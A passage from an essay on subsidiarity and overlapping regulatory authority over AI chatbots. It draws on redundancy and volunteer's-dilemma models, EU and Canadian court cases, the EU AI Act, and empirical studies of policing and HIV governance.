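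The drug-question example changes in the same way. Suppose that instead of settling on the midpoint, the provinces leave the common rule to a central body that each province has an equal chance of controlling. The winner imposes its ideal and loses nothing, while the other province loses 4², or 16. Each province's expected loss is therefore 8, twice its loss at the midpoint. A spillover loss of 5 justified a common rule at the midpoint, but it is too small to justify this one.

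A central body that always sets the rule halfway between what the two delegates ask for also gives each side a reason to send an extreme delegate. The west gains by sending one who wants 0, and the east by sending one who wants 10. The rule is 5 again, but the delegates are now the most extreme people available. Besley and Coate found something similar for a cooperative legislature when spillovers are large and the districts differ. The district that wants less spending elects someone who places no value on it, and the other elects someone who values it twice as much as its median voter does.

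Some of these results apply less well to AI norms. Provinces that share a refusal rule may not share a budget, so the overspending result is more relevant to a jointly funded testing agency. In Besley and Coate's model, spillovers are benefits, as when people enjoy the next district's park, so large spillovers reduce conflict by giving whoever holds power a reason to provide for both districts. But communities with opposed norms dislike each other's spillovers, so whichever one holds power has a reason to impose its own rule everywhere.

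The assumption of uniformity is even weaker for AI than for parks and roads. A developer can run the same model at 3 in the west and 7 in the east. Both provinces would then get the rule they want without having any authority over it. So the formula shows whether the rules should differ but not who should set them. The argument for giving the provinces authority has to be that a distant developer would not know what they want, or would have little reason to care. Begg and colleagues make the second point about governments, arguing that centralizing makes them less accountable, so policy can diverge from the interests of the communities it serves.

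### Several chances to catch a harm

In his 1969 article "Redundancy, Rationality, and the Problem of Duplication and Overlap", the political scientist Martin Landau defended the overlap between authorities that people who raise the fragmentation objection treat as a defect. Acquisition Talk's *Can defense acquisition become highly reliable?* (2022), a post on a military procurement blog, quotes his central argument. Landau drew on the mathematician John von Neumann's result that a system can be more reliable than any of its parts if it has enough spare ones. He argued that a system needs relatively few spares, because "arithmetic increases in redundancy" bring "geometric increases in reliability".

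Suppose *N* bodies check a chatbot, and each misses a particular harm with probability 0.25. If their errors are independent, the chance that all *N* miss it is 0.25^*N*, which is 0.0625 for two bodies and about 0.001 for five.

Landau also thought duplication helps an organization notice its mistakes. In a passage reproduced in Acquisition Talk's *DoD's attempt at rational calculus may be the height of folly* (2021), he wrote that an organization with only the minimum number of parts could not detect error. If a single authority approves a harmful setting, no other body can find the mistake.

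The calculation depends heavily on independence. *When Failure is an Option* (Downer 2009), a paper on how regulators use redundancy in aviation, collects cases in which engineers wrongly assumed independence. The Ariane 5 rocket had two identical guidance computers. On its first flight in 1996, one generated a number too large for it to handle and shut down, and the other did the same milliseconds later. In 1982, volcanic ash stopped all four engines of a Boeing 747, which the industry had thought practically impossible.

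Authorities over AI could fail together in much the same way. If five regulators all rely on the developer's own safety report, none of them will find a harm that the report omits. Suppose that 5 percent of harms are invisible to all five for this reason, and that each regulator misses a quarter of harms overall. The chance that all five miss a given harm is then about 0.05, roughly fifty times what it would be if they missed harms independently. Adding a sixth regulator that relies on the same report would hardly reduce that chance.

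A further difficulty, which Downer describes, is that a system with spare parts needs something to decide which part is working and when to switch. Engineers can't simply duplicate that component too, because the duplicates would need another one to choose between them. A polycentric arrangement has the same difficulty with whatever court or procedure supplies its tie-breaking rule, and adding more regulators does not protect anyone against a mistake there.

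Overlap also makes unnecessary refusals more common when any one body can order a refusal. Suppose five bodies each have that power over a chatbot, and each independently objects to a harmless answer one time in ten. The chance that none of them objects is 0.9^5, or about 0.59, so users lose about 41 percent of harmless answers. The same five bodies might catch nearly every dangerous answer. Whether the trade-off is worthwhile depends on how much worse a dangerous answer is than an unnecessary refusal, which the calculation does not establish.

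### Waiting for another body to act

Landau's argument treats the bodies like machine parts, which do their job unless they break. But an authority can also see a problem and decide to leave it to someone else. *Volunteer's Dilemma* (Diekmann 1985) models this situation. One volunteer is enough to provide something that everybody wants, but the volunteer has to give something up, so each player would rather another did it. If they all wait, nobody gets what they wanted.

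Let *U* be the benefit to each body if at least one of them deals with a harm, and let *K* be the cost of acting, which is smaller than *U*. Each body chooses without knowing what the others will do. Suppose each of the others stays out with probability *q*.

- A body that acts gets *U* − *K* for certain.
- A body that waits gets *U* unless all the other *N* − 1 bodies wait too, which happens with probability *q*^(*N*−1). Its expected gain is *U*(1 − *q*^(*N*−1)).

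If acting were the better option, every body would act, and any one of them could then gain by staying out. If staying out were better, nobody would act, and any one of them could gain by acting. So when all the bodies behave alike, the outcome is stable only if the two options are worth the same. Setting them equal gives *q*^(*N*−1) = *K*/*U*, so each body stays out with probability *q* = (*K*/*U*)^(1/(*N*−1)). Economists call this the symmetric mixed equilibrium, because every body randomizes in the same way and none can do better by changing. The chance that all *N* stay out is *q*^*N*, or (*K*/*U*)^(*N*/(*N*−1)).

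If acting costs a quarter of what it is worth, *K*/*U* is 0.25. The table sets the results beside those of Landau's argument.

| Number of bodies | Chance that all miss the harm, if each independently misses it with probability 0.25 | Chance that nobody acts, if each would rather another did and *K*/*U* is 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.0625 | 0.0625 |
| 3 | 0.016 | 0.125 |
| 5 | 0.001 | 0.18 |
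| 10 | 0.000001 | 0.21 |

The figures for two bodies match only because the example uses 0.25 for both the error rate and the ratio of cost to benefit. In the last column, a sole authority always acts, because the benefit exceeds the cost and it has nobody to wait for. Each body stays out 25 percent of the time when there are two and 71 percent of the time when there are five, so nobody acting is more likely with five bodies than with two.

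Each body can expect exactly *U* − *K*, the amount it would get by acting alone and bearing the whole cost, so it gains nothing from the presence of the others. Bergstrom (2012), in *Single-payer Volunteers' Dilemma*, considered a version in which several players can volunteer but only one, chosen by lot, has to perform the task. The chance that nobody volunteers still rises with the number of players.

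The prediction about group size needs some caution because laboratory experiments have not confirmed it. Real authorities can also communicate and take turns over the years, whereas the players in Diekmann's model decide only once and without communicating.

Something similar can happen when several bodies supervise one organization. Gailmard's *Multiple Principals and Oversight of Bureaucratic Policy-Making* models several legislative overseers who can each audit the same agency at a cost. The findings of one overseer's audit leak to the other overseers. For some audit costs, each overseer relies on the others, and together they audit less than would serve their joint interests. Regulators in several countries could likewise audit an AI developer too little if each expected to read the others' findings.

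In 2003, the legal scholar William Buzbee named the wider problem the "regulatory commons". He adapted the tragedy of the commons, in which users of a shared resource such as a pasture ruin it because each takes too much. Earlier writers had concentrated on the resource and its users. Buzbee argued that having many potential regulators gives them an incentive to neglect problems, so legislators and agencies can fail to address even widely recognized social ills. He was challenging a common assumption that the main danger is too much regulation.

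His argument and Diekmann's model support the fragmentation objection by explaining how a regulatory gap can persist even when each body knows about it, wants it closed and has the power to close it.

### Assigned duties, penalties and different motives

A defender of overlapping authority can reply that a sole authority is no safer in general. The zero in the table holds only if the authority finds action worthwhile. If acting would leave it worse off, it never acts, and the gap is certain to stay open.

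A national regulator may see little to gain from correcting a chatbot's medical answers in a language that few voters speak, while a health council run by speakers of that language may find it well worth the effort. If both have the power to act and the council knows that the regulator never will, the council corrects the answers itself instead of waiting. This happens because the two bodies have different motives, whereas the bodies in Diekmann's model are alike.

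Ting (2003), in *A Strategic Theory of Bureaucratic Redundancy*, models a political principal, such as a legislature, that decides how many agents to assign to the same task. The agents have their own policy preferences and choose how much effort to make. Redundancy can help the principal when the agents' preferences differ from its own. It helps less if even one agent's preferences are fairly close to the principal's, and several agents may then do worse than one because of collective action problems. The principal may also not need redundancy if it can terminate an agent's jurisdiction.

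In Ting's model, overlap is a kind of insurance against unsuitable authorities. A legislature that distrusts all its regulators has reason to give several of them power over chatbots. If it has found one it trusts, it has less reason to do so, and the overlap might make things worse. But the model assumes a principal who already knows what she wants the agents to achieve, and communities that disagree about a chatbot have no such principal.

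Changing the rules of the game can also reduce waiting. The volunteer's dilemma has *N* other equilibria, each with a different body acting while the rest stay out. The rest have no reason to join in, and the body that acts has no reason to stop, since nobody would replace it. Diekmann (1993) notes that players usually can't reach these equilibria without coordination. A law that assigns the duty to a named body provides that coordination.

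Such a law can undo the benefit Landau had in mind. If the named body misses a quarter of harms and the others have stopped looking, the chance of a miss rises from 0.001 back to 0.25. A better arrangement is to have all five keep checking and give one the duty to respond to whatever any of them finds.

Another option is to penalize inaction. *Cooperation as a volunteer's dilemma and the strategy of conflict* reports that increasing the damage from inaction makes someone more likely to act. In the example with five bodies, let *K* be 1 and *U* be 4, and suppose that each body pays a fine of 12 if none of them acts. The fine lowers the relevant ratio from *K*/*U*, or 1/4, to *K*/(*U* + 12), or 1/16, and the chance that nobody acts falls from about 0.18 to about 0.03.

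Both remedies require someone who can assign duties or collect fines. Within one country, a legislature or a court could do this. Across borders, the members of a polycentric arrangement would have to accept a shared rule in advance, and each might prefer to leave the work of enforcing it to another member.

### Bodies that want opposite things

The models of overlap assume that everyone agrees on which outcomes are harmful. In the dispute over the religious school's AI tutor, the ministry thinks it is harmful for the tutor to stay silent about contraception, and the school thinks it is harmful for the tutor to answer. If both check the tutor, the second check doesn't make the first more reliable, because each counts as a failure what the other counts as a success. Neither would wait for the other to act, since they want different actions. The developer would receive two incompatible orders,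 and neither Landau's calculation nor Diekmann's gives it a reason to follow one over the other.

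## How courts and parliaments have applied subsidiarity

When two bodies give a developer incompatible orders, a court with authority over both can choose between the orders. Court cases also test subsidiarity more rigorously than invented examples do, because judges have to reach a result and explain it. The Court of Justice of the European Union, which can annul the Union's laws, has heard subsidiarity arguments since the 1990s. The Supreme Court of Canada has also used the principle, although the constitution's text does not mention it.

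### The European test

A judge applying Article 5(3) of the Treaty on European Union first asks whether the Union has exclusive competence in the area, as it does over customs duties. If it does, subsidiarity does not apply. The European Committee of the Regions' *Guide on Subsidiarity* (2024) gives the example of a 2022 case about a regulation on the Union's own budget. The Court held that only the Union could make rules about its own functioning, so there was no lower level to consider. The Union shares competence over the internal market with its member states, so for most of its rules on products and services, including those on AI, the judge goes on to the next two steps.

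Those steps are the treaty's two conditions in order, first that the member states fall short and then that the Union would do better. The Union has to meet both, so a government that wants to block a measure should need to show only that one of them is unmet.

A protocol to the EU treaties requires each proposal to come with a detailed statement on subsidiarity, supported by figures where possible. National parliaments check the proposal first, and the Court can check the law once the Union has adopted it. These procedures did not settle what subsidiarity meant. Miettinen and Tervo repeat a story that in 1992 Jacques Delors, then president of the European Commission, jokingly offered a prize for a definition.

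### Working hours and bank deposits

A 1993 directive gave workers at least eleven hours' rest a day, a weekly day off, four weeks' paid leave and an average working week of no more than 48 hours. In *Judgment of the Court of Justice, United Kingdom v Council, Case C-84/94* (1996), the British government asked the Court of Justice of the European Union to annul it. The government pointed out that countries regulated working time very differently. It argued that nobody had shown a cross-border problem that national laws could not handle, or a clear benefit from acting together. It used subsidiarity to support a narrow reading of the Community's power over health and safety, and to argue that the directive was disproportionate, but did not plead it separately.

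The Court rejected the subsidiarity argument in one paragraph. The treaty required the Council, where the national governments meet to make law, to harmonize health and safety conditions while improving them. The Court held that once the Council had found this necessary, setting minimum requirements "necessarily presupposes Community-wide action". When the argument came up again under proportionality, the Court rejected it "at the outset" because it had already dealt with the need for Community action.

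The Court's reasoning is valid but establishes very little. No single country can harmonize everyone's laws, just as no single school could meet the ministry's national aim in the tutor case. But Britain's complaint was that countries could protect their own workers well enough under different rules, and the Court did not examine whether that was true.

Britain did win one point. The directive said that the weekly rest period should in principle include Sunday, although it left the final choice to the member states in view of their cultural, ethnic and religious diversity. The Court annulled the sentence about Sunday because the Council had not explained why Sunday had more to do with health than any other day. It relied on the limits of the power the Council had used, which is a matter of conferral, a separate principle from subsidiarity. One could also make a good subsidiarity argument,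 because Sunday rest concerns religion and local custom more than anything else in the directive does.

Germany tried a narrower argument against a 1994 directive on deposit guarantees. The directive generally required banks to join a scheme that would cover each depositor for at least 20,000 ecu, the unit of account that preceded the euro. Germany, which had voted against the directive, argued in court that the legislature had failed to explain why the member states could not achieve the directive's aims themselves. It did not claim that the directive breached subsidiarity.

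The Court of Justice found the explanation for Community action in the directive's preamble. According to the preamble, the effects cross borders when a bank with foreign branches fails, and the member states' response to a 1986 Commission recommendation on deposit-guarantee schemes had not fully achieved the desired result. The Court added that the preamble did not have to mention subsidiarity by name.

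That recommendation is better evidence than anything in the working time case, because it bears on whether the member states could do the job themselves. The Community had first left the matter to them and could point to the results. This is close to the ordinary sense of subsidiarity, in which the larger body helps after the smaller ones have had a chance to act. But because of how Germany had framed its case, the Court had to decide only whether the legislature had given reasons, not whether those reasons were good.

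### Roaming charges and menthol cigarettes

In 2007 the European Union capped the retail prices that mobile operators could charge their customers for calls abroad and the wholesale prices that networks could charge each other for carrying those calls. Vodafone and other operators challenged the caps. Central action is easy to justify for the wholesale cap, because the Spanish regulator has no control over what a Swedish network charges when a Spanish customer makes a call in Sweden. The retail cap is harder to justify, since the Spanish regulator could limit what a Spanish company charges its own customers.

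The Court of Justice upheld both caps in 2010 because retail and wholesale charges depend on each other. In the passages that the Committee of the Regions reproduces, the Court said that lowering retail charges alone would have been liable to disrupt the roaming market, and that the legislature "could legitimately take the view" that it had to regulate both. This is the Court's most convincing subsidiarity argument because it identifies a spillover between countries that economists could in principle measure. If the two charges had been independent, the argument for a Union retail cap would have been much weaker. However, the Court did not require the legislature to prove that the charges were linked, only to hold a legitimate view on the question.

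A 2014 EU directive banned tobacco products with flavours such as menthol, but allowed menthol cigarettes to stay on the market until May 2020. Poland, where many people smoked menthol cigarettes and companies made them, asked the Court of Justice of the European Union to annul the ban. In *Poland v. EU* (2016), Poland argued that subsidiarity should concern only the public health objective, not the trade objective, because national rules on menthol did not differ and there was no trade barrier to remove. It said the effects on health and jobs were essentially local, so the countries where people smoked menthol cigarettes could deal with those effects more effectively.

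The Court disputed some of Poland's facts, noting that menthol had a larger share of the national market than of the Union market in at least eight member states besides the three Poland had named. Its main answer, which did not depend on these facts, concerned the directive's two objectives, a smoothly functioning market and a high level of health protection. The Court said that even if member states might protect health better on their own, leaving the matter to them could entrench or create differences between national rules, which would defeat the market objective. Because the two objectives were interdependent, the legislature could legitimately decide that the Union was better placed to pursue both.

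The Court's framing of the question also favored the Union. It quoted both conditions of Article 5(3), but then asked only whether the legislature was entitled to consider, "on the basis of a detailed statement", that the Union could better achieve the objective. It later said that subsidiarity "requires only" this, leaving out the condition that member states cannot sufficiently achieve the objective. In practice, the Court mostly applied the effectiveness reading and deferred to the legislature's judgment.

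Poland also complained that the directive's statement on subsidiarity was a standard formula with no real content. The Court replied that the Commission's proposal and its impact assessment, a study of the likely effects, contained enough information. It added that Poland had taken part in making the directive and so could not claim to be unaware of the reasons for it.

Tobacco companies brought a similar challenge through the English courts. In *Judgment of the Court (Second Chamber)*, the Philip Morris case, the Court of Justice of the European Union gave largely the same answer about menthol. It also held that the directive allowed member states to impose further rules on aspects of packaging that the directive had not harmonized. Member states therefore kept some room for stricter rules, but because of the directive's wording rather than the subsidiarity argument.

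### Why the Union keeps winning

Miettinen and Tervo write that the Court has never annulled a Union measure on subsidiarity grounds. The Committee of the Regions, which can sue over subsidiarity, groups the case law under six criteria. The Court found no breach in any of the examples the Committee gives for the first five.

Two of those criteria show how easily Union action can be justified. One justifies a Union measure when national legislation is absent, and another when national laws differ widely. The Union could therefore justify a rule on chatbots whether member states had no rules or very different ones. Even the prospect of differences can support Union action. In the roaming case, the legislature acted partly to forestall laws that member states would probably have passed.

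The EU's unbroken record of wins in subsidiarity cases does not by itself show that the principle is empty. The Commission may drop its weakest ideas before anyone can challenge them, and governments that object may get changes during negotiations. Judges are also reluctant to second-guess political choices on any ground. The Court's reasoning is better evidence. In the working time and menthol cases, it accepted an objective that only common rules could achieve, which left little for subsidiarity to decide.

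Gareth Davies, a scholar of European law, argued in a 2006 article in the *Common Market Law Review* that the subsidiarity test favors the Union over its member states. The Union's powers are largely defined by goals, above all the creation of a single market, and almost any national rule can hinder trade. The test takes the Union's goal as given and covers only who can best achieve it, not whether it is worth what a country gives up for it. Davies thought a proper proportionality test would do better because it could weigh the Union's gain against the loss of national autonomy.

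This is the legal counterpart of Follesdal's point about ultimate objectives. The Estonian school that wanted its own teaching sequence was in the same position, because it would have lost if the shared aim had been uniformity.

Davies's diagnosis is persuasive, but his remedy would require the Court of Justice to review proportionality more strictly. When Poland also challenged the menthol ban as disproportionate, the Court asked only whether the ban was "manifestly inappropriate" or went manifestly beyond what was necessary. It noted that cigarette consumption was expected to fall by 0.5 to 0.8 percent over five years and held that a heavier effect on one country did not make the law disproportionate. A stricter Court would have to decide how much national autonomy is worth, and under the decision test, that is a further value that subsidiarity does not supply.

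Defenders of subsidiarity can answer that it works by forcing legislators to give reasons. George Bermann, an American law professor, argued in "Taking Subsidiarity Seriously" (1994) that judges are badly placed to decide which level of government would do a job better, but can competently check whether the legislature seriously considered leaving it to the member states. The deposit case shows what good reasons would include, since the legislature could say what the member states had been urged to do and how much of it they had done.

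The Court has not required much of this kind of answer. In the deposit case it accepted reasons that did not mention subsidiarity, and in the menthol case it accepted reasons from an impact assessment. According to the Committee of the Regions, it required no quantitative or qualitative indicators in the working time case. A stricter duty to give reasons could stop a careless proposal but not a careful one that openly aimed for uniform rules.

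### The yellow card

Under the European Union's protocol, national parliaments can object to a proposal before it becomes law. Within eight weeks of receiving a draft, a parliament or one of its chambers can send a reasoned opinion explaining why it thinks the draft breaches subsidiarity. Each parliament has two votes, or one per chamber if it has two chambers. Each parliament or chamber decides whether to consult regional parliaments that have legislative powers.

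If the opinions represent at least a third of all the votes, the body that made the proposal must review it. This is known as the yellow card. A quarter is enough for proposals on police cooperation and criminal justice. After the review, the Commission may maintain, amend or withdraw its proposal, but it has to give reasons.

A stronger procedure, the orange card, applies to ordinary legislation when the opinions represent a simple majority of the votes. If the Commission then maintains its proposal, the European Parliament or the Council can stop it on subsidiarity grounds. Both procedures leave the decision to EU institutions.

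National parliaments reached the yellow card threshold in 2012, 2013 and 2016.

| Year | Proposal | Votes against (votes needed) | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | Rules on strikes that affect cross-border business | 19 (18) | The Commission withdrew it |
| 2013 | A European prosecutor for fraud against the Union's budget | 18 (14) | The Commission maintained it, and 20 member states created the office in 2017 |
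| 2016 | Pay and conditions of workers whose employers post them to another member state | 22 (19) | The Commission maintained it, and it became law in 2018 |

The 2012 withdrawal is less clearly a success for subsidiarity than it looks, because the Commission denied that the proposal breached the principle. It said it was withdrawing the proposal because it was unlikely to get enough political support. Every government in the Council had to agree to the measure, so the national parliaments' opinions showed that it would probably fail even if it complied with the principle.

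Many of the objectors also cared more about what the rule on strikes would be than about who should set it. Trade unions feared that the proposal would put the right to strike below the freedom to do business across borders. Follesdal argues that subsidiarity can justify both the Union's legal order and the European human rights system, but cannot determine whether market freedoms or human rights come first when they conflict.

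The dispute over the prosecutor's office came closer to being about which level should act. Several parliaments thought that national prosecutors could pursue fraud against the Union's budget, perhaps with more help from existing Union agencies. The Commission answered that national efforts had been uneven and too weak. Both sides were arguing about whether member states could sufficiently achieve an agreed objective, which is what Article 5(3) is supposed to test. The countries that wanted the office set it up without the rest, as the treaty allowed, so neither side had to win the argument.

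This kind of arrangement could work for some AI norms. Countries that wanted a joint body to test chatbots for schools could create one without waiting for the others. The arrangement would not help if the norm had to be the same for everyone, or if the countries that stayed out were causing the harm.

In 2016, ten of the eleven countries whose parliaments objected to the new pay rules for posted workers were in central and eastern Europe. Companies there often posted workers to richer countries and competed partly on labour costs, which the rules would raise. The Commission replied that posting workers is cross-border by nature, so the Union had to set the rules. The objectors had a serious economic interest to defend, but subsidiarity was a poor argument for it. They relied on subsidiarity because the procedure allowed no other ground for objection.

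### Pesticides and fertility clinics in Canada

In 1991 the town of Hudson, near Montreal, banned the use of pesticides except in listed places and for listed purposes. Two lawn-care companies challenged the by-law. They held provincial licences and used federally approved products, and they argued that the town had no power to stop them.

The Supreme Court of Canada unanimously upheld the by-law in *Spraytech* (2001). Justice L'Heureux-Dubé opened with subsidiarity, which she described as the idea that law is often best made by a level of government that is both effective and closest to the citizens affected. She then found the town's authority in a Quebec statute that let municipalities make by-laws for the general welfare. Justice LeBel, writing for three of the seven judges, reached the same result from the statute and stressed that municipalities remain creatures of the provinces. Subsidiarity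 would not have saved the by-law if Quebec had repealed the provision.

The companies also argued that the by-law conflicted with federal and provincial law. The Court asked whether it was impossible to obey the by-law and those laws at once, and found that a company could obey all three by not spraying. Federal law controlled which products companies could sell, provincial law required licences, and the town limited where people could spray.

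This makes *Spraytech* a better example of polycentric governance than of subsidiarity. Three authorities had overlapping powers, and a shared test determined when their rules clashed. The same test would let several authorities restrict a chatbot, because the chatbot could satisfy them all by following the strictest rule. The test therefore favors whichever authority wants more refusals, whether local or national. But if the ministry ordered the religious school's tutor to answer a question that the school's rules required it to decline, the tutor could not obey both. Canadian courts resolve such clashes between valid federal and provincial laws in favor of the higher level, the federal government.

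The judges of the Supreme Court of Canada disagreed about subsidiarity in *Reference re Assisted Human Reproduction Act* (2010). A federal statute banned practices such as human cloning and also regulated fertility treatment and related research, partly through licences. Quebec accepted the bans but argued that much of the regulation belonged to the provinces, which run hospitals and regulate medicine.

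Four judges, led by Chief Justice McLachlin, would have upheld all the disputed provisions as criminal law, which is a federal power. Four others, led by Justices LeBel and Deschamps, would have struck them all down. Justice Cromwell, the ninth judge, decided the outcome by upholding some provisions and rejecting others, without relying on subsidiarity.

LeBel and Deschamps wrote that if any doubt remained about where the provisions belonged, subsidiarity would favor the provinces. McLachlin answered that subsidiarity could not override the constitution's division of powers. She read *Spraytech* as allowing lower levels of government to add to federal rules, not as preventing the federal government from making them.

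The judges had the same statute and precedent before them, but they disagreed mainly about subsidiarity's legal force, so the case does not prove the indeterminacy objection. McLachlin argued that the principle could not limit a valid federal law, not that it supported federal control. LeBel and Deschamps had already concluded that the provisions were provincial and treated subsidiarity as a fallback, so it did not decide their votes. The case fits Da Silva's view that something other than subsidiarity allocates powers, although here it was the text of a constitution and not a moral value.

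### The European Union's AI Act

When the Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, it gave two main reasons for acting at Union level. The first was that member states could not achieve the law's objectives alone, because AI systems often rely on large and varied datasets and can be part of any product or service that circulates in the internal market. The second was that an emerging patchwork of national rules would obstruct trade and fail to protect safety and fundamental rights evenly across the Union.

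The second reason closely resembles the one in the menthol case. It was also mostly a prediction, because member states had so far considered AI laws more than they had passed them. That would hardly matter under the Court's approach. Once the objective is a single market with common rules, it counts for little that a few years of different national AI laws could show which ones worked.

The proposal did not trigger a yellow card. In its original form, it left most supervision to national authorities, with a European board to coordinate them. This division is consistent with subsidiarity, since the Union made the rules and the countries enforced them, but that does not show that subsidiarity produced it. The Commission largely copied the model that the Union has long used to regulate products such as machinery and toys.

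The largest shift of authority to the centre came later. The 2021 proposal had no separate rules for general-purpose models, the large models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Legislators added these rules during negotiations that ended in December 2023, about a year after ChatGPT appeared. The final law gave the Commission exclusive power to enforce the rules, which it exercises through its new AI Office. National authorities kept most of the supervision of high-risk systems, such as those employers use to screen job applicants.

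There is a reasonable subsidiarity argument for this change. A few companies make these models, each model reaches every member state, and few national regulators could hire enough people able to test one. But the national parliaments' eight-week subsidiarity review had ended in 2021, long before the legislators agreed on the change. The Committee of the Regions warns that amendments can introduce new subsidiarity problems and tells its members to follow a proposal through the whole procedure. National governments did approve the change in the Council, but the subsidiarity review had examined a proposal that divided authority differently.

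In November 2025, the Commission proposed moving more supervision to the AI Office as part of the Digital Omnibus package of amendments. The AI Office would generally be the only supervisor of an AI system built on a general-purpose model when the same company makes both. It would also supervise AI systems that are part of very large online platforms or search engines.

Under that proposal, the AI Office would supervise a tutor that OpenAI built on its own model, while the Estonian authorities would normally supervise a tutor that an Estonian company built on the same model. The two tutors might give the same pupils the same answers. The proposal assigns supervision according to who made the product and who has the expertise to inspect it, not which community the answers affect. This may be a sensible way to divide inspection, but it is not based on subsidiarity.

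Article 5(3) does little to prevent such amendments, because member states cannot amend a Union regulation on their own. The article also allows the Union to act "only if and in so far as" necessary, which could support an argument for returning some supervision to national authorities. A government would have to make that argument to the legislature, because the Court's record gives little reason to expect that judges would insist on it.

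## What studies of overlapping authorities have found

The AI Act divides supervision between the Commission and national authorities. A court can find such a division lawful without knowing whether it works, and the Act is too new to have much of a record. But researchers have studied older arrangements in policing, health care and water management, where several authorities have worked side by side.

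### Small and large police departments

Reformers wanted to merge metropolitan governments, and several national commissions similarly recommended eliminating most small police departments in the United States. In 1970, the political scientist Elinor Ostrom and her colleagues began studying whether such mergers would improve policing. *Using Citizen Surveys to Evaluate the Organization of Policing* (Whitaker, Ostrom and Parks, 1977) summarizes their studies.

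The researchers started with three independent towns on the edge of Indianapolis, each with 12,000 to 16,000 people and 18 to 25 police officers. People were already speculating that the city would take over these departments because they were ineffective. Each town bordered a neighbourhood served by the Indianapolis police, a force of more than 1,100. The researchers chose neighbourhoods that closely resembled the towns, so all six areas were white, middle-class and made up of single-family houses. They then surveyed residents instead of using police records, because departments record crime differently and may change how they record it once someone uses the records to judge them.

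The Indianapolis police did no better than the town police on any measure. People in the city neighbourhoods were victims of crime more often than people in the towns. The city police helped them less often, responded more slowly and followed up less, and fewer residents called their police outstanding.

The costs were harder to compare. Indianapolis spent $21.33 per resident on policing across the city, but the researchers estimated that the three neighbourhoods received only $10.72 worth per resident. The towns spent $12.76 per resident, about 19 percent more than the neighbourhoods received, so higher spending may explain part of their advantage. Whitaker and colleagues drew no conclusion about which kind of department was more efficient.

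Colleagues repeated the study in Grand Rapids and Nashville and again found that residents preferred the smaller forces. They also checked whether residents preferred small departments because those departments were more lenient, but the police stopped residents at almost the same rate in each matched set. In Chicago, Ostrom and Whitaker compared two poor Black villages with three similar neighbourhoods inside the city. The city spent about 14 times as much per resident, yet its residents were no more likely to report good experiences with the police.

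In 1972 the researchers extended the comparison to 44 neighbourhoods in and around St. Louis. The table gives the percentage of neighbourhoods in each group that did better than average on some of the researchers' measures.

| Measure | 10 or fewer officers (9 neighbourhoods) | 11 to 76 officers (24 neighbourhoods) | 436 or 2,200 officers (11 neighbourhoods) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer residents were victims of crime | 78 | 42 | 45 |
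| Police helped more residents | 33 | 67 | 36 |
| Fewer residents knew someone the police had mistreated | 44 | 46 | 63 |
| More residents said the police respond very rapidly | 33 | 79 | 9 |
| More residents said the police treat everyone equally | 78 | 46 | 45 |

Medium-sized departments did best on speed and help, and the largest did best on mistreatment, so smaller was not always better. The groups are also small, so the 9 percent in the last column is a single neighbourhood. But the commissions had expected large departments to do better in general, and the St. Louis results give little support for that.

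These studies mostly compared departments of different sizes rather than comparing one authority with several. The town police patrolled the town and the city police patrolled the neighbourhood next door, so each resident had one main force. In her 2009 Nobel lecture, Elinor Ostrom reported that later research on 80 metropolitan areas had rarely found more than one department providing the same service to the same people. That is a good answer to the reformers' complaint about duplication, but it also means that the police studies contain little evidence about what happens when two authorities give different orders on the same matter.

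In a 1973 reanalysis of a national survey, Ostrom and Parks came closest to testing whether the number of authorities matters. Reformers had predicted that fewer police jurisdictions would mean better and cheaper policing. The evidence went against this prediction when Ostrom and Parks counted jurisdictions per 100,000 inhabitants, but gave it some support, particularly on cost, when they used the absolute number.

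Some later work on policing is less encouraging about local control. *Re-Evaluating Community Policing in a Polycentric System* (2016) reviews evidence that community policing, which many American departments later adopted, has generally been ineffective. It attributes the failures to strategic interaction among federal, state and local agencies. This evidence is more directly relevant to overlapping authority than the comparison of matched neighbourhoods, because all three levels of government were involved in the same policy.

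For *Police as Place-Consolidators*, Gordon spent a year observing two districts of a police department that was moving decisions closer to the neighbourhoods. The police based their local strategies partly on ideas that stressed the violence of Black neighbourhoods and the economic value of white ones. Gordon did not compare departments, so her study does not test the effect of department size. It does show that officials can pay closer attention to a neighbourhood without treating its residents as equals.

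The police research gives modest support to subsidiarity's presumption that the local body should set an AI system's norms, at least where residents broadly agree on what they want. Nearly everyone wants the police to come quickly, but the religious school and the ministry don't share a standard for what makes a good AI tutor.

### HIV policy in South Africa

In South Africa's Eastern Cape, national, provincial and municipal governments worked on HIV alongside foreign donors and charities, an overlap that the police studies mostly lacked. Lieberman (2011), in *The perils of polycentric governance of infectious disease in South Africa*, combined a survey of local councillors, structured interviews in four municipalities and a national survey of citizens. He found accountability gaps and obstacles to delivering services.

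He describes some of these obstacles in a shorter account, *How should infectious disease be governed to promote efficacy and accountability?* In some areas, the municipality and the province both ran local clinics. These duplicated some services and came into conflict over money, since the provincial clinics generally had more. Municipalities ran health programs, often with money from the province or the national government, which made it hard to hire people for long or keep the programs going. Charities brought money and new projects but complained about the time they spent reporting to donors such as PEPFAR, the American government's AIDS program.

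Lieberman thinks that advocates of shared governance recommend "coordination" as a method when it is actually a goal. Rival organizations, he argues, have little reason to coordinate without incentives and enforceable penalties. He compares recommending coordination without these to taking children to a candy store and telling them to choose the healthiest snacks.

His evidence shows that these problems occurred, but not how much overlap contributed to them. He had no similar province under a single authority to compare with the Eastern Cape, and he calls for more research without recommending a particular structure. South African provinces also differ in ways that have little to do with how many bodies share a task, and a poor province could have bad clinics under almost any division of authority. *Reconciling the science and policy divide*, an article on antiretroviral treatment, reports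 34.8 public doctors per 100,000 people in the Western Cape and 20.7 in Limpopo, where more than half of health professional posts were vacant.

South Africa's history also gives a strong reason to distrust a single centre. President Thabo Mbeki publicly doubted that HIV causes AIDS, and his government delayed antiretroviral treatment. Pride Chigwedere and colleagues estimated in 2008 that the lack of a timely treatment program had led to the loss of more than 330,000 lives. The charity Médecins Sans Frontières, working with the Western Cape government, began treating patients in the township of Khayelitsha in 2001, about three years before the national program started. The national government had allowed only a few pilot sites to provide a drug that protects babies from infection, and in 2002 the Constitutional Court ordered it to lift that restriction.

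This is the kind of insurance that Ting's model describes. A country with only one health authority would have saved the cost of duplicate clinics, but it would have had nobody else to start treatment during those years. The Eastern Cape and Khayelitsha cases are compatible, because overlap can waste money in ordinary times and save lives when the main authority refuses to act. A system's designer has to judge whether waste or refusal is the greater danger.

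### Who answers for a failure

An accountability gap can arise because people don't know which body is responsible, because they know but can't punish it, or because each body blames another. These failures need different remedies, but critics of polycentric governance often fail to distinguish them.

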